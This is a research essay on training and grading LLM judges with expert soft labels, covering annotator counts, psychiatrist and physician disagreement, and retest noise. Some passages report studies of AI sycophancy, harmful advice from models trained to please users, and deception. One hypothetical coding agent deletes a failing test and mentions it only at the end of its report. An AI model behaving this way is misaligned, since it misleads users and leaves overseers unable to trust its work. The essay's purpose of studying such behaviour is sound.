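Labels with a typical error of 0.26 can still be useful for training because a judge learns from thousands of them at once. Suppose clinicians would split 7 to 3 on each of 1,000 similar comparisons, and a developer collects one clinician's vote on each. Every label is 0 or 1, so it is off by at least 0.3. But about 700 of the labels are 1s, and the typical error in their average is $\sqrt{0.21/1000}$, or 0.014. The errors also cancel in the average gradient, so a judge that learns what these comparisons have in common will end up predicting close to 70%.

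In a theoretical argument along these lines, *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar, 2017) shows that labelling many examples once is better than labelling fewer examples several times, provided the workers are accurate enough. Its analysis treats disagreement as error around a true label, but the cancelling works the same way when the target is a share.

However, the errors have to be unrelated to the content. If one unusually strict clinician labels every comparison about medication, the judge will learn her standard for medication, and more of her labels won't help. The judge must also not memorise individual votes. The image classifier in Gheibi and Ghazizadeh's experiment did badly with one fixed vote per photograph because it memorised them.

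Grading is harder because the label errors no longer cancel on any one item. Imagine a perfect judge that gives 70% to each of these comparisons. If you grade it against the votes of three clinicians, it will appear wrong by 0.21 on average. Its expected squared error is 0.07, all from the labels. A worse judge that gives 60% would score 0.08. With enough comparisons you could tell that the first judge is better, but you would learn almost nothing from the three votes on any single comparison about which judge was right.

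This helps to explain why researchers give opposite advice about test sets. Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don’t Label Twice*, prove that with a large enough budget, the best way to find out which of two classifiers is more accurate is normally to buy one label each for as many items as possible. They assume that each item has a correct yes-or-no answer, which is whatever most of the population would say. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, treat the whole distribution of answers as the truth. In their simulations, fitted to real crowd ratings, 5 to 10 ratings per item were too few for many common metrics, and with a fixed budget it could be worth collecting as many as 100. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026), in *Forest vs Tree*, found that getting reproducible results on the smallest possible budget almost always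 took more than 10 raters per item.

A judge of ambiguous behaviour is supposed to predict how experts divide, so the second group's advice fits it better. Even that advice may recommend too few raters, because the same raters usually label many items and their habits affect all of those labels. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounted for this in DICES, a collection of chatbot conversations that crowd raters judged for safety. For one metric, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100.

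### How much each extra annotator adds

*Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on training. Kohli used 3,113 sentence pairs from ChaosNLI, which crowdworkers had labelled according to whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli drew random subsamples of 3 to 100 annotators per pair, trained a small language model on the share of annotators who chose each label, and tested it on 467 pairs it had not seen.

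The study used two main measures. KL divergence is zero when the model's predicted answer shares match people's exactly, and it rises as the difference grows. Entropy measures how evenly answers are spread, so it is zero for a unanimous vote. Entropy correlation tests whether the model is most uncertain about the items that divide people most. In the table, 0% is the result of training on majority votes, and 100% is the result of training on the answer shares from all 100 annotators. Each figure averages five training runs, with five subsamples in each.

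| Annotators per item | KL divergence | Share of the gain | Entropy correlation | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote only | 0.232 | 0% | 0.482 | 0% |
| 3 | 0.154 | 81% | 0.569 | 51% |
| 5 | 0.149 | 85% | 0.588 | 62% |
| 10 | 0.144 | 91% | 0.608 | 74% |
| 20 | 0.140 | 94% | 0.633 | 89% |
| 50 | 0.137 | 98% | 0.648 | 98% |
| 100 | 0.135 | 100% | 0.652 | 100% |

Three annotators provide most of the improvement in KL divergence, which depends mainly on the share of the most popular answer. Entropy also depends on the rarer answers, which a small sample often misses. A developer who only wants roughly correct probabilities could therefore stop at about ten annotators, while one who wants the judge to recognise divisive behaviour might need twenty to fifty.

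The results also show noise in the labels averaging out in training. The entropy of three people's votes correlates at only 0.44 with the entropy of all 100 votes on the same item. The model trained on three votes per item reached 0.57 on new items, so its predictions matched the level of disagreement better than its training labels did. With ten votes per item, the labels had a higher correlation (0.74) than the model (0.61).

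Kohli also tested whether label smoothing could provide the same benefit without extra annotation. At five strengths of smoothing, the entropy correlation stayed between 0.45 and 0.49, about the same as for majority votes, while full soft labels reached 0.64. The heaviest smoothing beat soft labels on the third of items where people disagreed most, with a KL divergence of 0.143 against 0.167. But on the clearest third, its divergence was more than twice as high, at 0.265 against 0.121.

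A model trained on these annotators' votes might have learned something peculiar to them, so Kohli repeated the comparison with 80 annotators for training and the other 20 for testing. Soft labels again did better than the best smoothing, with an entropy correlation of 0.58 against 0.42 and a KL divergence of 0.171 against 0.212. This supports using soft labels, but Kohli did not repeat the subsampling with held-out annotators, so it doesn't test the numbers in the table.

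Light shrinkage helped. With ten annotators, a prior worth one vote, split across the three answers, reduced the KL divergence from 0.150 to 0.137, almost as low as with 100 annotators. With three annotators, a prior worth three votes raised the divergence from 0.160 to 0.209. By that standard, the four imaginary votes in the clinicians' example would be too many for a panel of three, at least if the panel's disagreements resembled ChaosNLI's.

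The exact thresholds may not carry over to expert judgements of chatbots. A larger model needed more annotators, and twenty gave only 78% of the gain in entropy correlation. Kohli also ran a test, which he calls exploratory, on DICES, a dataset closer to judging AI behaviour. There, three annotators gave 90% of the gain in KL divergence and 62% of the gain in entropy correlation. Twenty gave 97% and 90%. The ChaosNLI experiments always used all 100 annotators to choose when to stop training, which a developer with a small panel could not do.

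Twenty also appears in research on polarization, where opinions gather around separate peaks instead of one. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, studied how much polarization comes from differences between groups of annotators, such as men and women. When they repeatedly sampled different numbers of annotators, their estimates became steadier up to about twenty annotators per item and improved only slightly after that. Some variation remained however many annotators they used.

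This evidence comes almost entirely from DICES, because the other datasets had only five or six annotators for most items. Most DICES items weren't polarized, so a dataset with more divisive items might need a different number of annotators. The measure needs at least three people in each group, so a panel of ten clinicians from four professions is too small.

### Spending scarce expert time

Kohli kept the set of items fixed, so the study can't show whether a developer should buy more votes per item or more items. A good reason to spread votes across more items is that the first few votes on an item are the most informative. In *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting*, Wen, Zhang and Tan (2026) predicted one annotator's emotion label for a conversation from the labels of two others. On one dataset, seeing the first label reduced the logarithmic penalty by 0.58, and seeing the second reduced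 it by a further 0.22. Two other datasets showed the same pattern.

But labelling a few items many times can help too. *Learning with Different Amounts of Annotation* (Zhang, Gong and Choi, 2021) compared two ways to distribute 150,000 labels across sentence pairs. The first gave one label each to 150,000 pairs. The second gave one label each to 145,000 pairs and ten each to another 500. Training on the single labels first and the 500 pairs afterwards reduced the KL divergence from 0.57 to 0.22. It made little difference whether the heavily labelled pairs had 5, 10 or 20 labels each. The improvement may be partly due to the choice of pairs, because the 500 came from ChaosNLI, like the test items, while the pairs with single labels came from older datasets.

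A developer who already has an LLM judge can also use it to choose which items experts should label. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, argues that more expert votes can reduce the judge's uncertainty about how experts would divide (its epistemic uncertainty) but not the disagreement itself, so sending experts the items on which the judge is least certain wastes their time.

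Lail's model separates the two by treating the judge's prediction as a prior. Suppose the judge predicts that 90% of clinicians would choose the direct reply, and each of its predictions has proved about as informative as five expert votes. The model starts with 4.5 votes for the direct reply and 0.5 against. If one clinician then votes for the direct reply and another votes against it, the totals become 5.5 and 1.5, and the estimate falls to 79%. A regression on the labels already collected determines how many votes each prediction is worth.

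The total number of real and imaginary votes, here seven, shows how much information the estimate is based on. An estimate of 50% based on five votes could easily be wrong, while the same estimate based on a hundred votes means experts really are divided. Entropy can't distinguish these cases because it is the same in both.

Lail first tested this on 500 imaginary three-sided dice, where the right answer was known. The judge, a commercial language model, read a description of each die and predicted how 100 rolls would turn out. The estimate of the judge's ignorance correlated at 0.66 with the judge's actual error and at only 0.08 with how unpredictable the die was. The judge's own stated confidence was no help, averaging 91 out of 100 when the description gave no information and 15 when it was informative enough for almost perfect predictions.

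On ChaosNLI, Lail gave each item between 0 and 10 human labels, then used different rules to choose a tenth of the items for more. The figures show how much closer the new labels brought the estimates to people's actual shares, added up over all the chosen items:

| Rule for choosing items | Error removed |
|---|---|
| Highest estimated ignorance | 15.0 |
| Fewest labels so far | 14.3 |
| Highest entropy | 8.2 |
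| Random choice | 8.3 |

Choosing by ignorance removed 83% more error than choosing by entropy, which did no better than chance. But Lail acknowledges that picking the items with the fewest labels did about as well as choosing by ignorance. In the regression, nearly every prediction was worth about five labels, so differences in the model's knowledge came almost entirely from the number of human labels. Lail's method might do better where a judge's knowledge varies widely between subjects, but no public dataset has both that variation and enough labels per item to test it. Lail's planned main comparison used a slightly different score, which removed 12.7 units, and its advantage over entropy was inconclusive.

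*Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) gives what looks like the opposite advice, which is to assign more annotators to items that are likely to divide opinion. Lail's formula for the value of one more label shows when each approach makes sense. For two options, the value is

$$\frac{2p(1-p)}{(e+1)^2}$$

where $p$ is the current estimate and $e$ is the total number of real and imaginary votes. Suppose every prediction is worth five votes. If neither of two comparisons has any expert votes, one with an estimate of 50% is worth 2.8 times as much attention as one with an estimate of 90%. If the first already has ten votes and the second still has none, the second is worth about 2.6 times as much as the first. It is therefore sensible to even out the number of votes first, then favour the comparisons that seem likely to divide experts.

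Suppose a developer can pay twenty clinicians for 100 judgements each. All twenty could judge the same 50 randomly chosen comparisons, which the developer would keep for testing the trained judge. Each clinician could then judge 50 others alone, giving 1,000 more comparisons for training. The developer should assign these at random too, so that the labels for one kind of behaviour don't mostly reflect one clinician's habits. Fifty test comparisons would give only a rough measure of whether the judge recognises disagreement, but 500 comparisons with two votes each would be worse, because two clinicians often disagree by chance.

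## How much do experts disagree about model behaviour, and why?

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) reports that three psychiatrists gave quite different scores to the same chatbot replies, even after an hour and a half of training on the same rating scales. The paper argues that they differed because they had different ideas of good care, not because they made mistakes. If so, it is worth training a judge to reproduce such a panel's split votes. There is strong evidence that the psychiatrists disagreed, but weaker evidence about why.

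### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

The researchers wrote 90 messages from imaginary users, nine for each of ten risks, such as supporting suicidal thoughts or going along with a delusion. The messages varied in how severe the problem was and how openly the user described it. One user with a drinking problem says they are drinking far more than before, while another says only that their after-work routine has become more "elaborate". Four models (GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2) each answered every message, producing 360 replies.

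Each psychiatrist scored every reply from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on eight factors, without knowing which model had written it. In the 90-minute session beforehand, they had reviewed the scales, scored practice replies and discussed where they differed. The table shows the intraclass correlation for a single rater, followed by each psychiatrist's average score:

| Factor | Intraclass correlation | A | B | C |
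|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

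Under the guidelines the researchers used, anything below 0.40 is poor, and no factor reached 0.40. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised the figures to between 0.22 and 0.56.

The psychiatrists' scores were close on average, despite the low correlations. Jafari and colleagues also measured the average distance of a reply's three scores from their mean. If two psychiatrists give a 4 and the third gives a 5, this distance is 0.44. It averaged between 0.46 and 0.60 for each of the ten risks, so a typical disagreement was slightly larger than in this example.

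Replies that might reinforce hallucinations (0.602) or support suicidal thoughts (0.598) divided the psychiatrists most, followed by those about self-harm and delusions. Replies to users with ADHD divided them least. Seven of the ten most contested replies concerned suicide or self-harm. The difference in disagreement between suicide and ADHD was statistically significant, but comparing a risk near the top of the list with the one at the bottom makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Each risk had only 36 replies, so the exact order is uncertain. It is still worrying that these experts agreed least on some of the topics where a bad reply could do the most harm.

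### Three outlooks

After the scoring, the researchers interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes. Psychiatrist A first asked whether a reply could hurt someone, and generally passed replies that couldn't. Psychiatrist B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, since a safe reply can be so cold that the person closes the chat. Psychiatrist C stressed that a reply that works in one cultural community might be completely wrong in another, and that the chatbot knows very little about the user's circumstances. These differences matter more than the ones over length and format that often divided crowdworkers in Zhang and colleagues' study.

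The boundaries factor shows how an expert's outlook can affect their scores. It measures how clearly a reply explains the chatbot's limits and advises the user when to get professional help. Expert C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2, because C reserved high scores for replies that explicitly reminded the user they were talking to an AI and not a professional. Expert A was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 replies that A scored as 4.

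Jafari and colleagues doubt that more training would have closed this gap. They argue that one psychiatrist would have had to abandon a clinical philosophy, and that a longer discussion might have produced conformity instead of real agreement.

Part of the gap may come from the scale. A 2 describes a reply that has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment. A 4 requires a clear statement of the chatbot's role and a recommendation to seek care when warranted. A reply that recommends care, diagnoses nothing and never mentions that it comes from an AI fits neither description. C based the score on the missing disclaimer, while A based it on the good advice. They seem to disagree about whether a chatbot must say what it is, but they also had to decide how to score a reply that does half of what a 4 requires.

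The harm scores don't fit the researchers' explanation. The researchers say C saw the replies as more dangerous and less helpful than the other psychiatrists did, because C gave the highest harm scores. But a 5 on these scales means no foreseeable harm, so C rated the replies safer than the others did. C may still have had a consistent view, that the replies were harmless but cold and unclear about their limits.

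The psychiatrists also didn't score all eight factors independently. Scores for the severity and the likelihood of harm had a correlation of 0.91, so the psychiatrists barely distinguished the two. B's scores for empathy and boundaries rose and fell together (0.90), while C's were almost unrelated (0.05).

The study had one psychiatrist per outlook, so it can't distinguish the effects of a school of thought from one person's habits. People who explain their scores afterwards may also give tidier reasons than the ones they used at the time. No one scored the same reply twice, so it isn't clear how many of these differences would recur.

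### Would a pairwise comparison remove the disagreement?

Strict and lenient raters can prefer the same reply, which is why Lamparth and colleagues turned MENTAT's slider scores into comparisons. The intraclass correlation in the psychiatrists' study instead counts a constant gap in strictness as disagreement:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{V_{\text{replies}}}{V_{\text{replies}} + V_{\text{raters}} + V_{\text{rest}}}$$

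Here $V_{\text{replies}}$ is the variance from differences between replies, $V_{\text{raters}}$ is the variance from differences in strictness, and $V_{\text{rest}}$ is the remaining variance. A version that ignored strictness would leave out $V_{\text{raters}}$.

The published figures limit how much difference that could make. On boundaries, the three psychiatrists' average scores have a variance of 0.82. Each psychiatrist's own scores also vary from reply to reply, and the reported averages and distributions imply that this variance is at least 0.32 on average. Leaving out strictness would therefore raise the correlation from 0.087 to at most

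$$0.087 \times \frac{0.32 + 0.82}{0.32} \approx 0.31$$

Differences in strictness can also explain why Krippendorff's alpha was −0.203 on this factor, a value that Jafari and colleagues interpret as structured disagreement worse than chance. Alpha compares the raters' agreement with the agreement expected if all their scores were randomly shuffled. If rater C nearly always gives a 2 and rater A never does, their scores match less often than shuffled scores would, even if both rank the replies the same way.

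But a correlation of 0.31 is still poor. The corrected correlation is at most 0.36 on active listening, where the psychiatrists' averages were close together, and it is below 0.40 on at least five of the eight factors. The psychiatrists must therefore also have differed about which replies were better.

The correlations may also be low because the replies were too similar. The average harm scores were all about 4 or higher, which left the psychiatrists few large differences to agree on. For example, if differences between replies account for 4 units of variance and everything else for 1, the intraclass correlation is 0.8. If the same raters judge more similar replies, whose differences account for only 0.25 units, the correlation falls to 0.2, even though the raters are just as careful.

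The study's public online repository, sisl's *lohfmh-dataset*, contains the messages, replies and ratings, so anyone could test this directly. The four replies to each message form six pairs, or 540 pairs in all. For each pair, one could check which reply each psychiatrist scored higher, then count how often they agreed. Nobody appears to have published this analysis. It would reveal little about boundaries, because C gave 92% of the replies a 2, so about 85% of C's pairs would be ties. C might well prefer one of two tied replies if asked to compare them directly.

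### What HealthBench shows about physicians

Raters have to imagine who is receiving the reply, and Psychiatrist B mentioned that they may disagree because they imagine different people. This cause of disagreement has little to do with clinical philosophy. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found signs of a similar problem in a much larger dataset.

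HealthBench includes 60,896 grades from 186 physicians. Each grade records whether one AI reply meets one criterion, yes or no. There are 29,511 such cases, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of them. Borgohain and Mariathas divided the variance in the grades into three parts:

| Source | Share of the variance |
|---|---|
| Which physician gave the grade | 2.4% |
| Which of the 34 criteria the grade was for | 15.8% |
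| Everything else | 81.8% |

The last row, "everything else", includes real differences between replies as well as unexplained disagreement, because the statistical model has no term for the individual case. If the physicians agreed on every grade, and each criterion had some replies that passed and some that failed, this row could still be above 80%.

The disagreement rate gives a better estimate of how much of the 81.8% residual is disagreement between physicians. About 77% of the grades were "yes", so two grades chosen at random from different cases would differ about $2 \times 0.77 \times 0.23 = 35\%$ of the time. Two physicians who graded the same case differed about 22% of the time. Dividing 22 by 35 suggests that about 63% of the variance comes from physicians disagreeing about the same case, and the other 37% from differences between cases and criteria. Since the criteria account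 for about 16%, real differences between replies probably make up about 20 percentage points of the residual.

The grading format also makes the residual look larger. Two physicians with almost the same opinion of a reply will give opposite grades if one thinks it just meets the criterion and the other thinks it just misses. About 94% of cases had exactly two graders, and nobody graded the same case twice. The data therefore can't show whether graders disagreed because the profession is divided, because one of them misread something, or because one would have graded differently another time. The residual would be large in any of these cases.

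Borgohain and Mariathas could hardly predict which cases would divide physicians. They found no significant difference in disagreement between any of the 300 pairs of medical specialties they compared. Simple features such as length and wording gave an AUROC of 0.58, where guessing scores 0.5, and models that used a numerical representation of the full text did no better than guessing. These results may understate how well a judge could learn to recognise divisive replies. Two graders often agree by chance on a divisive case, so even a perfect predictor would appear to make many mistakes.

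### Missing information

The most useful result comes from 8,526 cases in which physicians had separately classified the uncertainty in the user's message:

| Uncertainty in the message | Cases | Physicians disagreed | Odds compared with no uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Missing context or unclear wording | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 |

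The odds of disagreement were 28 to 72 when the message left something out and about 13 to 87 when it didn't, an odds ratio of 2.55.

Physicians can agree on how to answer an open medical question, for example by telling the patient that nobody yet knows which of two treatments works better. This may be why medical uncertainty made no difference to how much they disagreed. But if the patient doesn't mention her age or her other medicines, each physician has to guess.

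The comparison is observational, because nobody added the missing facts to the same messages and collected new grades. The criteria may also have differed between the groups. The three categories explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest this is partly because the categories describe whole messages, while a missing fact may matter for one reply or criterion but not another.

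Before training a judge on a split vote, it makes sense to check whether the experts were missing information. If clinicians disagree about replies to a distressed user because half of them assume she has a plan to harm herself, a note saying whether she does would probably reduce the disagreement. If the chatbot wouldn't know either, the clinicians should instead judge whether it ought to have asked.

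### Why individual raters matter more in one study

HealthBench's 2.4% measures only general leniency, or how readily a physician says "yes" across all cases, so it does not show that the rater's identity matters less there than among the psychiatrists. Psychiatrists B and C would look almost identical on that measure, because their averages over all eight factors were 3.76 and 3.64. Yet C scored the replies 1.4 points lower than B on boundaries and 0.8 points higher on both harm factors.

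An outlook is a pattern of being strict about some things and relaxed about others. When Borgohain and Mariathas allowed each physician to have a different standard for each criterion, these personal standards accounted for about half of the 15.8% previously attributed to the criteria. That would make them roughly three times as important as general leniency.

The designs also differ. HealthBench's physicians decided whether a reply met a stated criterion, while the psychiatrists chose from five levels and had more room to apply their own standards. One unusual rater also affects the results of a panel of three much more than those of a group of 186. Jafari and colleagues also deliberately chose psychiatrists with different specialties, theoretical approaches and patients.

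### Sycophancy, exploitation and deception

Researchers who label AI conduct often report much better agreement than the psychiatrists reached. Their raters and questions were very different, though.

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them too much. They gave models personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum whose members had decided that the person asking was in the wrong, then labelled whether each reply suggested that the person had done anything wrong. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained models to please simulated users, then rated how strongly the replies encouraged harmful behaviour or echoed the user's politics. In *DECOR*, Cai, Yeh and colleagues (2026) collected deception labels for replies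 to scenarios that pressured a model to mislead someone.

| Study | Who the raters were | What they judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | The paper's five authors, three per reply | Whether 300 replies suggested that the user did something wrong | 75% |
| Eshuijs and colleagues | The paper's three authors | How exploitative or sycophantic 150 replies were, from 1 to 5 | Krippendorff's alpha of 0.81 |
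| Cai and colleagues | Two specialists in research on deception by language models | Whether 600 replies were deceptive | 92%, or a kappa of 0.84 |

The sycophancy question looks the easiest, but the authors who answered it still disagreed about a quarter of the time. If they said "yes" and "no" about equally often, 75% agreement corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.5. Under the deliberately narrow definition, a reply wasn't sycophantic if it even hinted that the user was wrong. The authors probably disagreed about whether a reply contained such a hint. In one dilemma, a user wants quiet time after work and asks a friend to stop having people round. A reply might say that this is reasonable, but that the friend may have felt unwelcome. Some raters would take the second part as mild criticism and others as sympathy for both sides.

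Eshuijs and colleagues chose their 150 replies to cover a wide range of harmfulness, and the worst replies in such experiments can be blatant. One of their models told a user who was thinking of taking up smoking to stay thin to "Go for it!" Large differences between replies make high reliability easier to reach, as with the 4 units of variance in the earlier example. The team also compared each author's scores with the average of the other two authors' scores, which is steadier than a single person's score. The 0.81 therefore does not establish that authors are better raters than psychiatrists, or that harmful advice is easier to judge than empathy.

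Many of the deception scenarios were also clear-cut, because they involved an open request to mislead people. In one, a publicist has to invent a health problem to explain a celebrity's absence. The specialists disagreed more often about the education scenarios, which supplied a fifth of the replies but 26 of the 49 disagreements. Kappa was lowest there, at 0.55. Cai and colleagues explain that it was hard to tell strategic vagueness from the simplification that teachers use all the time. This makes education the part of their data that most resembles ambiguous behaviour.

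The specialists then discussed each disagreement until they settled on a single label. That may suit a benchmark that needs an answer key, but the final labels don't show which replies the specialists had disagreed on.

Authors may also agree more than outside experts would, because they have usually discussed the behaviour at length while designing the study. A developer who recruits clinicians or alignment researchers from different institutions may therefore find less agreement.

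### What a sharper definition changes

Detailed definitions can prevent some disagreements by telling raters where one category ends and another begins. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, used such definitions when they asked Prolific crowdworkers to check an automatic scorer's labels for persuasion, threats and false claims in conversations between AI agents. One agent was often trying to get the other's approval. If it stressed a business deadline, that counted as persuasion. If it said it would have the other agent's access revoked, that counted as a threat. A polite "thank you" was neither. Without these rules, each worker would have had to decide whether urgency counts as pressure, and whether pressure counts as a threat.

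Measured agreement also depends on how the question is asked. In the first part of the task, the workers answered from their own reading of the conversation. In the second, they saw statements that the scorer had already labelled and said whether each label seemed correct. The second method may overstate agreement, because it is easier to accept a plausible label than to think of a better one.

More precise questions also seem to help on the topic that divided the psychiatrists most. Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) studied replies to users with delusions or hallucinations in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*. They consulted clinical psychologists and psychiatrists, wrote seven yes-or-no questions, and reworded those that had poor agreement in a trial. Two raters then answered all seven questions about each of 64 replies and reached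 a kappa of 0.80.

Combining seven questions may inflate that figure. If the answer to one question is nearly always "yes" and the answer to another is nearly always "no", the combined answers look evenly mixed, so the agreement expected by chance is low. Two raters who just gave the usual answer to each question would then get a high kappa.

Agreement is high mainly because these questions are about what a reply does, not whether it is good. One is whether the reply challenges or questions the user's delusion. Reese and colleagues had already decided, with clinical advice, that doing so is unlikely to help and could make the condition worse. A psychiatrist who thinks gentle questioning can help would still have to answer "yes" when a reply does it, so her answer doesn't show that she disagrees with the standard.

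Sharpening a definition can therefore remove the disagreement that a soft label is meant to record, as well as unwanted confusion. A developer can avoid this by asking two separate questions. Psychiatrists A and C should give the same answer to "Does the reply say that it comes from an AI?", and if they don't, the wording needs work. They really differ on "Should it have said so?", so the soft label should be the share of psychiatrists who answer "yes" to that second question.

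### Alignment researchers

There seems to be no published study in which alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems behave as intended, independently graded ambiguous transcripts and reported how their grades differed. Such a study would need cases like a coding agent that deletes a failing test and mentions it only near the end of a long report. One researcher might call this deception, another might call it careless communication, and a third might ask whether the user had told the agent to get all the tests passing. The two deception specialists in Cai and colleagues' study did something similar, but many of their cases were clear, and two graders are too few to show how opinion varies across the profession.

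## Would the same disagreement appear again?

Like the three psychiatrists, the ten clinicians who split 7 to 3 judged each reply only once. A developer could repeat the clinicians' comparison in four ways, and a label might pass one of these tests and fail another:

| What changes | What a different split would mean for the training target |
|---|---|
| The date: the same clinicians judge again | Single votes are partly noise, or the clinicians have changed their views. The share can still hold if the changes cancel out. |
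| The people: ten others from the same pool judge | The panel was too small, or conditions changed. A judge would learn the habits of ten people. |
| The pool: crisis-line workers judge, or clinicians in another country | The label describes one group, so the developer must decide whose views the judge should predict. |
| The question: the same clinicians answer a reworded one | The label depends on the wording, so a judge trained on one question may be wrong about the other. |

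In *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity*, Amidei (2020) borrows three terms from Klaus Krippendorff. Stability is an annotator's agreement with her own earlier answers. Researchers usually measure it with a test–retest, in which she judges the same items again later. Reproducibility is agreement between annotators. Accuracy is closeness to a given standard, which ambiguous behaviour doesn't have. Amidei points out that poor stability damages both reproducibility and accuracy.

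### What a retest reveals

A retest can distinguish a panel whose members waver from one that is firmly split. Suppose the ten clinicians compare the two replies again a month later. If each picks the direct reply 70% of the time, the chance that a clinician makes the same choice twice is $0.7^2 + 0.3^2$, or 58%. If seven always pick the direct reply and three never do, every choice repeats.

In the wavering panel, about four clinicians, nearly half the members, would change their vote. Roughly two would switch in each direction, so the label would stay near 0.7.

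Ten clinicians and one comparison are enough to tell these extremes apart, because a wavering panel would repeat all ten choices only 0.4% of the time. For mixtures of the two, we can use the leans from Saravanan and colleagues' model, which run from −1 to +1. A clinician with a lean of $m$ picks the first reply with probability $(1+m)/2$, so she repeats her choice with probability $(1+m^2)/2$. The average of $m^2$ across clinicians is $\mu^2 + \tau$, where $\mu$ is the average lean and $\tau$ is the persistent disagreement. If $R$ is the share of choices that repeat, then

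$$R = \frac{1 + \mu^2 + \tau}{2}, \qquad \tau = 2R - 1 - \mu^2$$

| Panel behind a label of 0.7 | Choices that repeat | Persistent disagreement, $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers | 58% | 0 |
| Four prefer the direct reply; six see no difference and toss a coin | 70% | 0.24 |
| Seven always pick the direct reply; three never do | 100% | 0.84 |

A repeat rate of 70% doesn't prove that six clinicians see no difference, since other mixtures would produce it too.

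The gap between rounds can be too short or too long. After ten minutes, a clinician may remember her answer and repeat it to be consistent, which makes her look steadier than she is. After a year, she may have good reasons to answer differently.

### How changing votes distort a label

Occasion noise also changes the label itself. Suppose each clinician has a settled view but records the opposite one with probability $e$, perhaps because she is tired or misreads a sentence. If a share $p$ of clinicians really prefer the direct reply, the expected label is

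$$p(1-e) + (1-p)e = e + (1-2e)p$$

A retest gives an estimate of $e$, the chance that a clinician records the opposite of her real view. She repeats her choice if she records her real view both times or the opposite view both times, so the repeat rate is $(1-e)^2 + e^2$. If 68% of choices repeat, $e(1-e)$ is 0.16 and $e$ is 0.2. A value of 0.8 also fits, but it would mean that people usually record the opposite of what they think. With $e$ at 0.2, a true share of 0.7 would appear as $0.2 + 0.6 \times 0.7 = 0.62$, and a unanimous panel would appear as 0.8.

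The 68% comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which studies chatbots that remember personal details. Users recruited through Prolific compared two responses to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. One response drew on stored facts about them and the other didn't. Ten users returned after three days and repeated a total of 75 choices without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response as before in 51 cases.

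Strong preferences repeated more often than weak ones. When users had first called a response much better, they chose it again in 34 of 46 cases (74%), compared with 17 of 29 (59%) when they had called it slightly better. These rates imply values of $e$ of about 0.15 and 0.29:

| True share | Label if preferences are strong | Label at the overall rate | Label if preferences are slight |
|---|---|---|---|
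| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.71 |

Based on the last cell, a label of 0.7 could also come from a panel in which every clinician slightly prefers the direct reply. If the clinicians changed their answers as often as these users did, they would split about 7 to 3.

Occasion noise acts as unintended label smoothing, so a judge trained on the noisy labels will be underconfident. For a true split of 70–30, its score gap will settle at 0.49 instead of 0.85.

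The noise also makes panels more expensive, because the developer needs more experts to detect the same split. At $e = 0.2$, telling a 70–30 split from an even one takes about 65 experts instead of 20, because the noise shrinks the expected split to 62–38.

#### When to correct for it

In principle, a developer could reverse the formula. A recorded label of 0.7 would become $(0.7 - 0.2)/0.6$, or about 0.83. But a recorded label of 0.9 would become about 1.17, which is above the maximum of 1. A small panel can reach 0.9 by chance, but if a panel of a hundred clinicians does, the formula's assumptions are wrong for that comparison.

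The formula assumes the same flip rate for every item, every expert and both directions. It also assumes that flips are independent, that nobody really changes her mind and that there are no ties. The least plausible assumption is that the rate is the same for all items, because people probably hesitate more over close calls. The users' results fit this, although a difference of 15 percentage points between groups of 46 and 29 choices could easily be due to chance.

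The overall repeat rate is also uncertain. With 75 choices, it could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 78%, which puts $e$ between 0.13 and 0.31. Some of the 24 changes may not have been reversals, because a repeat answer of "about the same" seems to count as a change.

Repeat ratings also can't show whether choosing the gentler reply is an error. If every clinician picks the direct reply 80% of the time, the label is 0.8 and 68% of choices are the same the second time. The same numbers would arise if every clinician really preferred the direct reply but chose the gentler one by mistake 20% of the time. Correcting the label to 1 makes sense only if choosing the gentler reply is a mistake.

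The slight preferences repeated so poorly that the researchers tested their models only on the strong ones. That gives a cleaner test of whether a model can predict clear preferences. But a developer who did the same with ambiguous behaviour would discard many of the comparisons that soft labels are meant for.

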